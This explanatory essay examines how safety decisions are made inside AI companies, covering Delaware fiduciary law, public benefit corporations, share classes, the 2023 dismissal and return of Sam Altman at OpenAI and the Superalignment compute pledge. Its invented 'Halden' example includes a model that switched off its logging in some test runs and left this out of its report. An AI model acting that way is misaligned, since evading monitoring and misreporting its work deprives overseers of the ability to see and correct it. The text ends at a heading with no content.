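# Who decides on safety inside AI companies: researchers, executives, boards and investors

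## How decisions and money pass between researchers, executives, boards and investors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They also employ people to do alignment work, which is research and engineering meant to make an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and to detect when it does not. People inside each company decide how much compute (the chips and running time for training, testing and operating models) that work gets, whether a training run stops, and whether a finished model goes on sale. Company law determines who may make these decisions and who may overrule them, and the company's financing strongly influences what each choice costs.

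In the standard corporate structure, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board picks and oversees the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlined this structure in 2023 when explaining how its own differs. It added that most large US companies, itself included, incorporate in Delaware. Delaware law therefore governs much of what follows. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, the law's central provision places the business of every corporation under the direction of its board.

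### A release decision, followed upward

Halden, an invented company, plans to start selling a new model in nine days. A researcher on its testing team gives the model programming jobs and finds that in 14 of 400 runs it switched off the logging that lets staff see what it is doing, then left this out of its report. She decides how to run the tests and what to write down, but has no say over the launch. She also knows more about the problem than anyone else will, because she has read the 14 transcripts and noticed that 11 come from the longest jobs, which her tests barely covered and which customers will run all the time. If she presses her concern and is wrong, she can lose her standing with colleagues and perhaps her job, and with it any shares that Halden has promised but not yet given her.

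Her memo goes to an internal safety review. Halden has a safety framework, a written policy that sets which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides (Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy). Under Halden's framework, three senior people can recommend a delay, which the chief executive can reject. They have two days to read forty pages on this model. The summary gives a 3.5 percent rate of interference with logging in artificial tasks and lists a second monitor that engineers have since added. Both statements are true, but the detail about long jobs appears only in an appendix. If the reviewers delay a launch over a problem that turns out to be a fault in the test, they will find it harder to delay the next one.

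A chief executive deciding whether to launch or wait has one page from the reviewers, a sales forecast and a rumor about a competitor's launch date. His job depends on the board and his wealth on the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the holding of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about 237 million shares after the company's 2026 stock market listing, so each one-dollar fall in the share price costs him about $237 million on paper. A disastrous release would also lower the price, so a large holding doesn't simply favor speed. But the losses from a disaster may never happen, while those from waiting are fairly certain and come this quarter.

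Halden's board can overrule or replace him. It meets every two months, and the next meeting falls after the launch. Unless somebody calls a special meeting, the directors will learn of the result when they read on a slide that the release met the framework's conditions. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation's board, can itself stop a release. Directors risk losing their seats, damaging their reputations and, more rarely, being sued.

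Shareholders are at the top of the chain but know the least. They elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and charter changes, and otherwise read what the company publishes. They can lose only what they paid for their shares. Anyone else the model harms has no place in the chain. Anthropic pointed out that customers and suppliers can bargain over terms, but the general public has no contract through which to charge the company for the costs it imposes.

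### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, and they attribute the gap between the two to information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar enough, she does better to approve his proposal, because on her own she might choose something worse. The chief executive at Halden has the right to say no, but he has never heard about the long jobs, so whoever chose what went on the one page made a good part of his decision for him.

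The model behind this is simple enough to run by hand. The superior learns the facts about the possible projects with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she knows the facts, she picks her favorite and gets its full value, *B*. If only he knows them, he proposes his own favorite, she approves it, and she can expect a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how well their interests match. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected value, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

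*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose a board knows the facts in one case out of ten and its executives know them in nine out of ten. Then, in 100 cases, the board decides 10 on its own judgment and follows the executives' proposal in 81, and the other 9 lapse. With α at 0.6, the board gets about 59 percent of what it would get if it always knew the facts and made the choice itself. If it learned the facts in half of all cases, that would rise to 77 percent, provided the executives worked as hard as before. In the model they work less, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out. If *e* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the board would get 65 percent.

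Several of the results are relevant to Halden. Superiors lose real authority when they are overloaded or must decide in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. If reversing a project costs money once it has begun, the superior steps in only when the damage is larger than that cost, so a board that first looks at a model after launch will stop fewer releases than one that looks before. A subordinate whose interests diverge enough from his superior's does better to withhold information that would help her investigate. A chief executive has that motive if he suspects that the board would choose delay once it understood the appendix, and he can act on it without saying anything false.

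A footnote to the economists' model describes an exception that is important for safety. The uninformed superior normally approves proposals because even a project she would not have picked leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. But if one of the possible projects would do her real harm, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. This works only if she can verify the evidence. A board that regards some releases as potentially ruinous is in roughly this position, and a rule of "no launch without this test result" would give it real authority without making its members experts. Tests of AI models' behavior may not be good enough for this purpose, and Halden's were not for long jobs. The theory also covers only one superior and one subordinate, and the economists illustrated it with examples but no data from any company.

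### What directors owe, and when a court steps in

Directors have a *fiduciary duty*, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the corporation and its stockholders. Under the duty of loyalty, they may not put personal interests first or break the law for profit. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before deciding. They need to read only what is material to the decision, but *The Delaware Way* adds that they must read it critically. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then, a company's charter can exempt them from paying damages, though it cannot do so for disloyalty.

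Courts also apply a strong presumption in the directors' favor, called the *business judgment rule*. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and decide with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. Conflicts have recently become harder to show. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears such cases, gave a "heightened" presumption of disinterest to directors whom the board has found independent under stock exchange rules.

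The rule protects a decision to delay as much as a decision to launch. Halden's directors could read the memo, question the reviewers and launch, or they could delay for two months and forgo the revenue because they believe a scandal would cost shareholders more. Neither choice is likely to lose in court, so the law generally doesn't force a company to ship its product. The pressure to ship comes from stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue directors, and from directors' pay, which is often in shares. Anthropic concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests, whatever the law may permit.

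The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, while a separate duty to monitor, known as *Caremark* after the case that established it, covers their failures to act. Under the test quoted in H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a page from an open legal casebook, directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to oversee it. In either case, they must have known that they were not doing their duty. The law firm Wachtell Lipton notes that even gross negligence does not meet this standard. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers have owed the same duty within their own areas, so a chief executive or a head of safety could also face such a claim.

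In *Marchand*, decided in 2019, safety reporting to the board failed completely. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and its managers knew of food-safety problems, but Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) recounts that this information never reached the board. The managers chose whether their reports on operations would mention safety. The court held that this was not enough where compliance is "essential and mission critical," as quoted by JD Supra. In terms of formal and real authority, a board may leave many decisions to its managers, but it may not let them decide whether it hears about the central danger of the business.

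Two cases against Boeing's directors show the limits of a board's legal duty to oversee safety. After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a claim survived the motion to dismiss because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. Boeing settled, created a safety committee and made safety a standing item at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and shareholders sued again, this time with 95 pages of alleged warnings, most of them drawn from the board's own reports. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit in August 2026. Under the ruling, a report counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors, points clearly to illegality or impending harm to the company, and is closely tied to the damage that follows, and the directors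 consciously disregard it. The court also found that keeping production targets despite known, general safety risks was not bad faith.

Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can itself be a mission-critical risk, and that this changes what directors must be able to prove but not the standard they are held to. The first claim is hard to dispute for a company whose only product is an AI model. Halden's board would be exposed to liability if it had no channel for receiving test results. If it had one, and the directors discussed the 3.5 percent figure and launched on schedule, the second Boeing ruling suggests that they would be safe from liability.

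A warning that something is illegal seems to carry more weight than a warning that it is dangerous. In *Brewer v. Turner*, as summarized by National Law Review, a bank's former deputy general counsel wrote to the board that the bank's overdraft practices violated federal regulations. The directors took some steps to investigate, but the court still found that the allegations could amount to bad faith. Halden's researcher would probably have more leverage if she could name a rule that the release would break, but no such rule exists for much of what worries alignment researchers. Oversight claims against directors also don't often get far. Meta's shareholders brought an $8 billion claim to trial in July 2025, and it was perhaps the first against a public company's director to reach that stage, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page.

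### Money and compute, followed downward

An AI company gets money from investors who buy shares, from lenders and from customers, and its board approves the long-term plan for dividing it. Suppose Halden's board sets aside $5 billion for compute this year. An executive, rather than the board, then divides the chips between serving customers, training the next model and research, which includes the safety tests. Anthropic, for example, has a chief compute officer, Tom Brown, who is also one of its founders.

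Halden's researcher now asks for a thousand chips for ten days to rerun her tests on long jobs. The chips are already booked for training, so her request goes into a queue and is still waiting when the launch date passes, though nobody refused it. The person who set the order of the queue knew the bookings but had probably not read the transcripts, and his own stake was in keeping the next model on schedule. The decision about compute determined how much anyone would know at launch, without any vote on safety.

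Investors may also be suppliers. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, both of which rent out computing power. Such an investor can have authority over a company without holding any votes if the company needs another computing contract from it.

Anthropic has argued that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success pays for them. This is partly right, since a safety team at a company without money has little to test. But the argument can justify almost any release, since every release brings in revenue, and it doesn't help determine how long a delay would be too long. Anthropic also depends on investors for money. In its prospectus (the Form S-1 that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public),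 it warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's legal form. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise capital, which leaves the company with less to spend on chips.

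### What a public benefit corporation changes

That legal form is the *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Some shareholders have tried to get a similar result from ordinary companies. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta stockholder wanted directors to weigh harm to the wider economy, arguing that most investors hold diversified portfolios. The court was skeptical and observed that Delaware's system is flexible enough to let people set up such a company if they want one.

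Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require the directors of a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. If Halden were a PBC, its board could hold back the model for the public's sake alone, whereas the board of an ordinary corporation would have to connect the delay, at least loosely, to the stockholders' long-run interest.

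Section 365 also protects the directors. A person's interest in the public benefit does not give the directors a duty to that person, so a member of the public whom Halden's model harms cannot sue them for striking the balance badly. A director satisfies the duty to stockholders if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest over the balance. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so.

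Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares, a difference that matters mainly for large companies. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at listing at $1.5 trillion. At that value, going public would lower the minimum holding from $30 billion to $2 million. The plaintiffs would still have to overcome the protection in section 365, and they could argue that the board gave too little weight to profit.

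Stockholders would also need to know what the board did. A public benefit corporation must report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected by its conduct. The report must include the company's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and the facts about whether it met those objectives. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

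Courts had barely addressed these provisions in sales of control until July 29, 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash, and two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal. Stockholders sued, claiming among other things that the independent committee that evaluated the deal had breached its duties. Under a rule called *Revlon*, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best price. The court held that this duty does not bind PBC directors and dismissed all claims against them under the statutory protection (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, 2026). According to Reed Smith, the judge suggested a special, stricter review for such sales but did not have to apply it.

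So the protection works, at least for an independent committee and at the level of a trial court. But it would protect a Halden board that briefly weighed the public's interest and then launched as much as one that waited. Anthropic said it went further than PBC status because the form permits directors to balance public interests with profit but does not make them accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

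### Share classes and control

A company can change who votes by issuing several *share classes*, each with its own mix of votes and claims on profit. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class A shares on sale to the public carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, have the same economic rights but no general vote. A single Class F share, for a company that the founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profit. Public investors therefore cannot swing a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote," according to the prospectus as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

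US stock exchanges treat a business as a *controlled company* if one person, group or organization holds more than half of the votes for directors, and they excuse it from some of their rules on independent directors. Anthropic qualifies because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. Investors can tell from the label that somebody can outvote everyone else, but not whether that is a founder, a parent company or a trust.

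The table sets out four legal forms in their simplest versions. Real companies combine them: Anthropic is a PBC with a trust.

| Form | Who chooses the directors | What the directors must serve | Who can hold them to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | The corporation and its shareholders | Shareholders, by vote or lawsuit |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | A balance of shareholders' money, people affected and a stated public benefit | Shareholders; a suit over the balance needs the minimum holding |
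| Company controlled by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's mission | The nonprofit's board, itself answerable mainly to state attorneys general |
| Company with a trust electing directors | Trustees for some or most seats, shareholders for the rest | Whatever the company's form requires | Trustees, by electing and removing; shareholders, by lawsuit |

On paper, nonprofit control gives directors the most independence from investors. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors, according to TIME, had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November of that year, but he returned to the job five days later.

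## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

Altman was one of the six members of the board that dismissed him. The others who worked at OpenAI were Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to remove the chief executive, and investors had no vote.

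The six directors governed a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the for-profit companies that raised money and employed the staff. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft invested $13 billion, so at the highest multiple its cap would have taken effect only at $1.3 trillion. Microsoft therefore had nearly the same interest in growth as an ordinary shareholder, but no shareholder's vote. If the directors neglected the charity's purpose, typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them.

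Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. Microsoft did lack a vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

### Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023), but it gave no example. Brockman quit, and three others reportedly left too, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research (SiliconANGLE, *AI coup*, 2023).

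The directors then met the remaining executives. Sutskever recalled the meeting in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charity's mission. By his account, the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible because a charity director's duty is to the charity's purpose, and the company is only a means to it. But it was a poor way to win over executives whose help the board needed to keep the company running.

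Sutskever also testified that, that weekend, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and he recalled that none of the other directors did. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

By Sunday, negotiations over Altman's return had stalled over who would sit on the board. Murati was herself pressing for his return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and that day the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which assured all OpenAI employees that it had jobs for them. On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including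 Sutskever.

Most of the signatories had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a holding worth $100,000 at the old price would have sold for about $276,000. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering writing down their OpenAI stakes to zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at the $80 billion valuation.

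On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

No court, regulator or shareholder vote had overruled the directors. They could have stayed in office and kept Shear in charge. But if the staff had carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft, the board would have governed a company of a few dozen people that depended on Microsoft for its computing power.

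### What the directors knew, and from whom

In recorded testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's suit, Toner told the jury that no single event led to Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candor and his resistance to board oversight. In one of her examples, reported by the Daily Journal, the directors learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. McCauley said the nonprofit structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

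The process began when Sutskever confided in Toner. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least that long. He would not call it planning, because removal was not feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam." Sutskever then held weeks of secret talks with the three independent directors, as Farrow and Marantz (2026) recount in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a *New Yorker* investigation. One of the three, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots.

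Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked several of the people named in the memo whether its stories about them were true, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that it hadn't occurred to him to ask. He suggested people for the board to interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed up.

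The directors, who no longer trusted what Altman told them, relied heavily on what one of his deputies, Murati, had chosen to pass on. Under Aghion and Tirole's argument about formal and real authority, that gave her considerable influence over a decision in which she had no vote. Two days later she was working to reverse it. She has not withdrawn her criticism of Altman, though. In testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that he told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her.

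Two of the complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly to review models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had approved it. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarizing the *New Yorker* investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Altman did not mention it to the directors, and that McCauley heard of it informally after a board meeting. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test and then admitted it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, counts the episode among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

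On this account, Microsoft bypassed the review, and the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it. But Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leadership had not been told of the test at the time, so it is unclear what Altman could have told his directors and when.

The other complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. According to AI Directory, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. The same accusation appears in Sutskever's memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he had heard it only from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." Murati's testimony is better evidence than the memo because she has firsthand knowledge of what Altman told her. When asked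 at trial about the four witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading them, Altman said he did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

The directors might not have learned much even from a completed review. Toner described making AI models as closer to alchemy than chemistry and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. But if the safety board had reported regularly and directly to the directors, they would at least have known which models it had reviewed, without relying on Altman, Murati or a chance conversation.

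Toner's own seat was also in dispute. In October 2023 she published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he testified that at one point he supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner gone. If her account is right, Altman tried to change the board's membership by deceiving its members. It also means that Toner voted on whether to keep a chief executive who may have been trying to remove her.

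### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners.

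According to the summary, the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and the directors acted within their broad discretion. But they acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns, and they did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." A board may replace an executive without being forced to, so this conclusion doesn't show that the directors were wrong to dismiss him.

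The new directors had reason to want Altman cleared, because they owed their seats to the agreement that brought him back. This makes the findings in the old board's favor more credible. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. Toner and McCauley said in a statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (*OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, Techlife News, 2024).

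Altman rejoined the board after the review, together with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury she had worried that the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance that the present board would attempt another such dismissal.

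### Why the board lost

Altman's dismissal was lawful, as far as anyone has shown, but it is less clear that the board was acting as a check on safety. The directors were not deciding whether to release a model, and according to WilmerHale's summary, product safety was not their motive. Many people still saw Altman's return as a victory of investors and staff over a lawful safety check, and Microsoft, the venture capitalists and most of the employees who pressed for it did have a financial stake in the company.

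The record fits a dispute about candor better than one about safety. The directors cited candor when they dismissed Altman, Toner gave the same reason under oath, and WilmerHale accepted it. But a board that cannot trust what it hears about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, whatever its members think of the current model. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that none was required, the board could not have accepted it even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. The directors dismissed Altman over candor, and safety was an important part of why candor mattered, though the evidence on the two safety-board episodes was limited when they voted.

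The criticism that the board destroyed its own legitimacy is the best documented, because Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, largely agrees with it. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors gave the whole staff a one-sentence explanation for the removal of their chief executive and asked them to accept it. McCauley testified that the directors meanwhile heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say that there had been an "evil coup." Fear that Altman would interfere may justify the secrecy before the vote, but it can't explain why the directors stayed silent afterward. They may have wanted to protect Murati, whose screenshots would have identified her as a source.

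A fuller explanation might still have failed. Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman better than anyone else at the company, and both ended up supporting his return. Sutskever told the jury that he signed the staff letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. If that threat moved Sutskever, who had written the memo, a better public statement would probably not have held 700 others. The directors might have done better to suspend Altman while a law firm investigated, so that the inquiry came before the crisis. Even then, they would have needed an answer to Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

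### The "amoral drift" argument

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains the board's defeat through the way OpenAI paid for labor and computing power. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with public shareholders. A bidder might offer to buy such a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly social commitment. Each small shareholder knows that their shares will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and accept the higher price. Directors who expect this to happen drop the commitment themselves so that no bidder can profit from doing it. Hart and Zingales call this *amoral drift*. Their remedies, such as shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation, all take power away from shareholders.

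OpenAI had already taken that power away. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI was guarding against a threat that barely existed, while giving large stakes in its future profits to employees and to Microsoft, whom it could not replace. The chapter calls them *superstakeholders*. An employee paid only a salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, usually prefers a stable company to a risky one, because neither gains much if a gamble pays off. Owning shares gives them a reason to favor the gamble. Startups pay in shares because they are short of cash, and the scarcer the skill or computing power they need, the more shares they have to give. OpenAI's directors therefore faced people who wanted profit as much as any shareholder and could also shut the company down by leaving.

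The argument is right about who applied the pressure and how, but the evidence about their motives is weaker, and the chapter concedes that it can only speculate about what happened. Sutskever, who owned shares, testified that he was not worried about losing them that weekend. Employees without shares would also have had reason to fear their company's collapse. Anyone who left for Microsoft would have risked the share sale that supposedly motivated the letter, so the threat makes financial sense mainly as a bluff, or if the signatories expected Microsoft to make up their losses. "Drift" also suggests a gradual change of purpose, whereas November was a sudden fight that the board started.

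Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, instead attribute the trouble to the board's power itself. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of that profit to give up. Fried and Reiter think this conflict may be unmanageable. They found only one earlier example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, when it was a subsidiary of Unilever. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, called that arrangement a spectacular failure, but three companies are too few to show that such boards cannot work.

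Fried and Reiter's account explains why a clash was likely at OpenAI better than it explains why the board lost. The investors could not vote the directors out. They prevailed because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to employ them, the mechanism that *Amoral Drift* describes. But if Fried and Reiter are right, changing how employees are paid would remove only one source of pressure, since the investors would still want returns and the company would still need their money.

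*Amoral Drift* suggests paying employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, with an outside referee judging the results. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some harms may appear long after a typical three-year award has paid out. But employees paid this way would have had the same financial reason to sign the letter, because extra shares are also worth nothing when investors are thinking of valuing a company at zero. The chapter also proposes borrowing from socially minded lenders and paying staff in cash. One loan would not need repaying if the company met its social goals, and another would convert into shares if the founders abandoned them. This would weaken the link between employees' wealth and the company's valuation, but the chapter doubts that enough lenders exist to fund an AI company on those terms.

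## How much computing power safety teams get

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it then had to the problem its Superalignment team was working on. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, also sat on OpenAI's board until that November. Researchers may choose their own questions, but they need chips to run experiments on large models. OpenAI's leadership decided every quarter how many chips each team got, and so, in effect, which alignment research happened.

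### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team would study how to control superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI believed could arrive within the decade. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute." Most of the researchers would eventually be AI systems, so the team would need compute to run them as well as their experiments.

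OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike posted that this was "not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The commitment was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to Farrow and Marantz's *New Yorker* investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool." The promise therefore helped OpenAI keep staff before it had to provide all the computing power.

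OpenAI's promise was vague about both who would get the compute and when. The company promised it to the problem rather than to the team, and it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done outside the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

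If OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the team would get 80 units over four years under the first reading and 20 under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until the summer of 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

### A fixed amount in a growing company

The pledge covered compute secured "to date," so it was a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. In the table, total compute is assumed to triple every year, which is an illustrative rate and not a figure for OpenAI. The table also uses the most generous reading of the schedule, with the full 20 units available every year.

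| Time since the pledge | Total compute | Pledged compute | Pledged share | Compute needed to keep a 20 percent share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 year | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 2 years | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 180 |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% | 540 |

If the total only doubled each year, the share would be 10 percent after one year and 5 percent after two. OpenAI's total compute has clearly grown. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year before, and the world's supply was also growing.

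Whether the shrinking share matters depends on the research. Twenty units can run the same experiments in 2025 as in 2023, so a team studying small models loses nothing. But a team that has to test its methods on the company's newest models needs more computing power for each experiment as the models grow. Superalignment was meant to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2023, so it would probably have needed a share of the growing total.

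### What the team received

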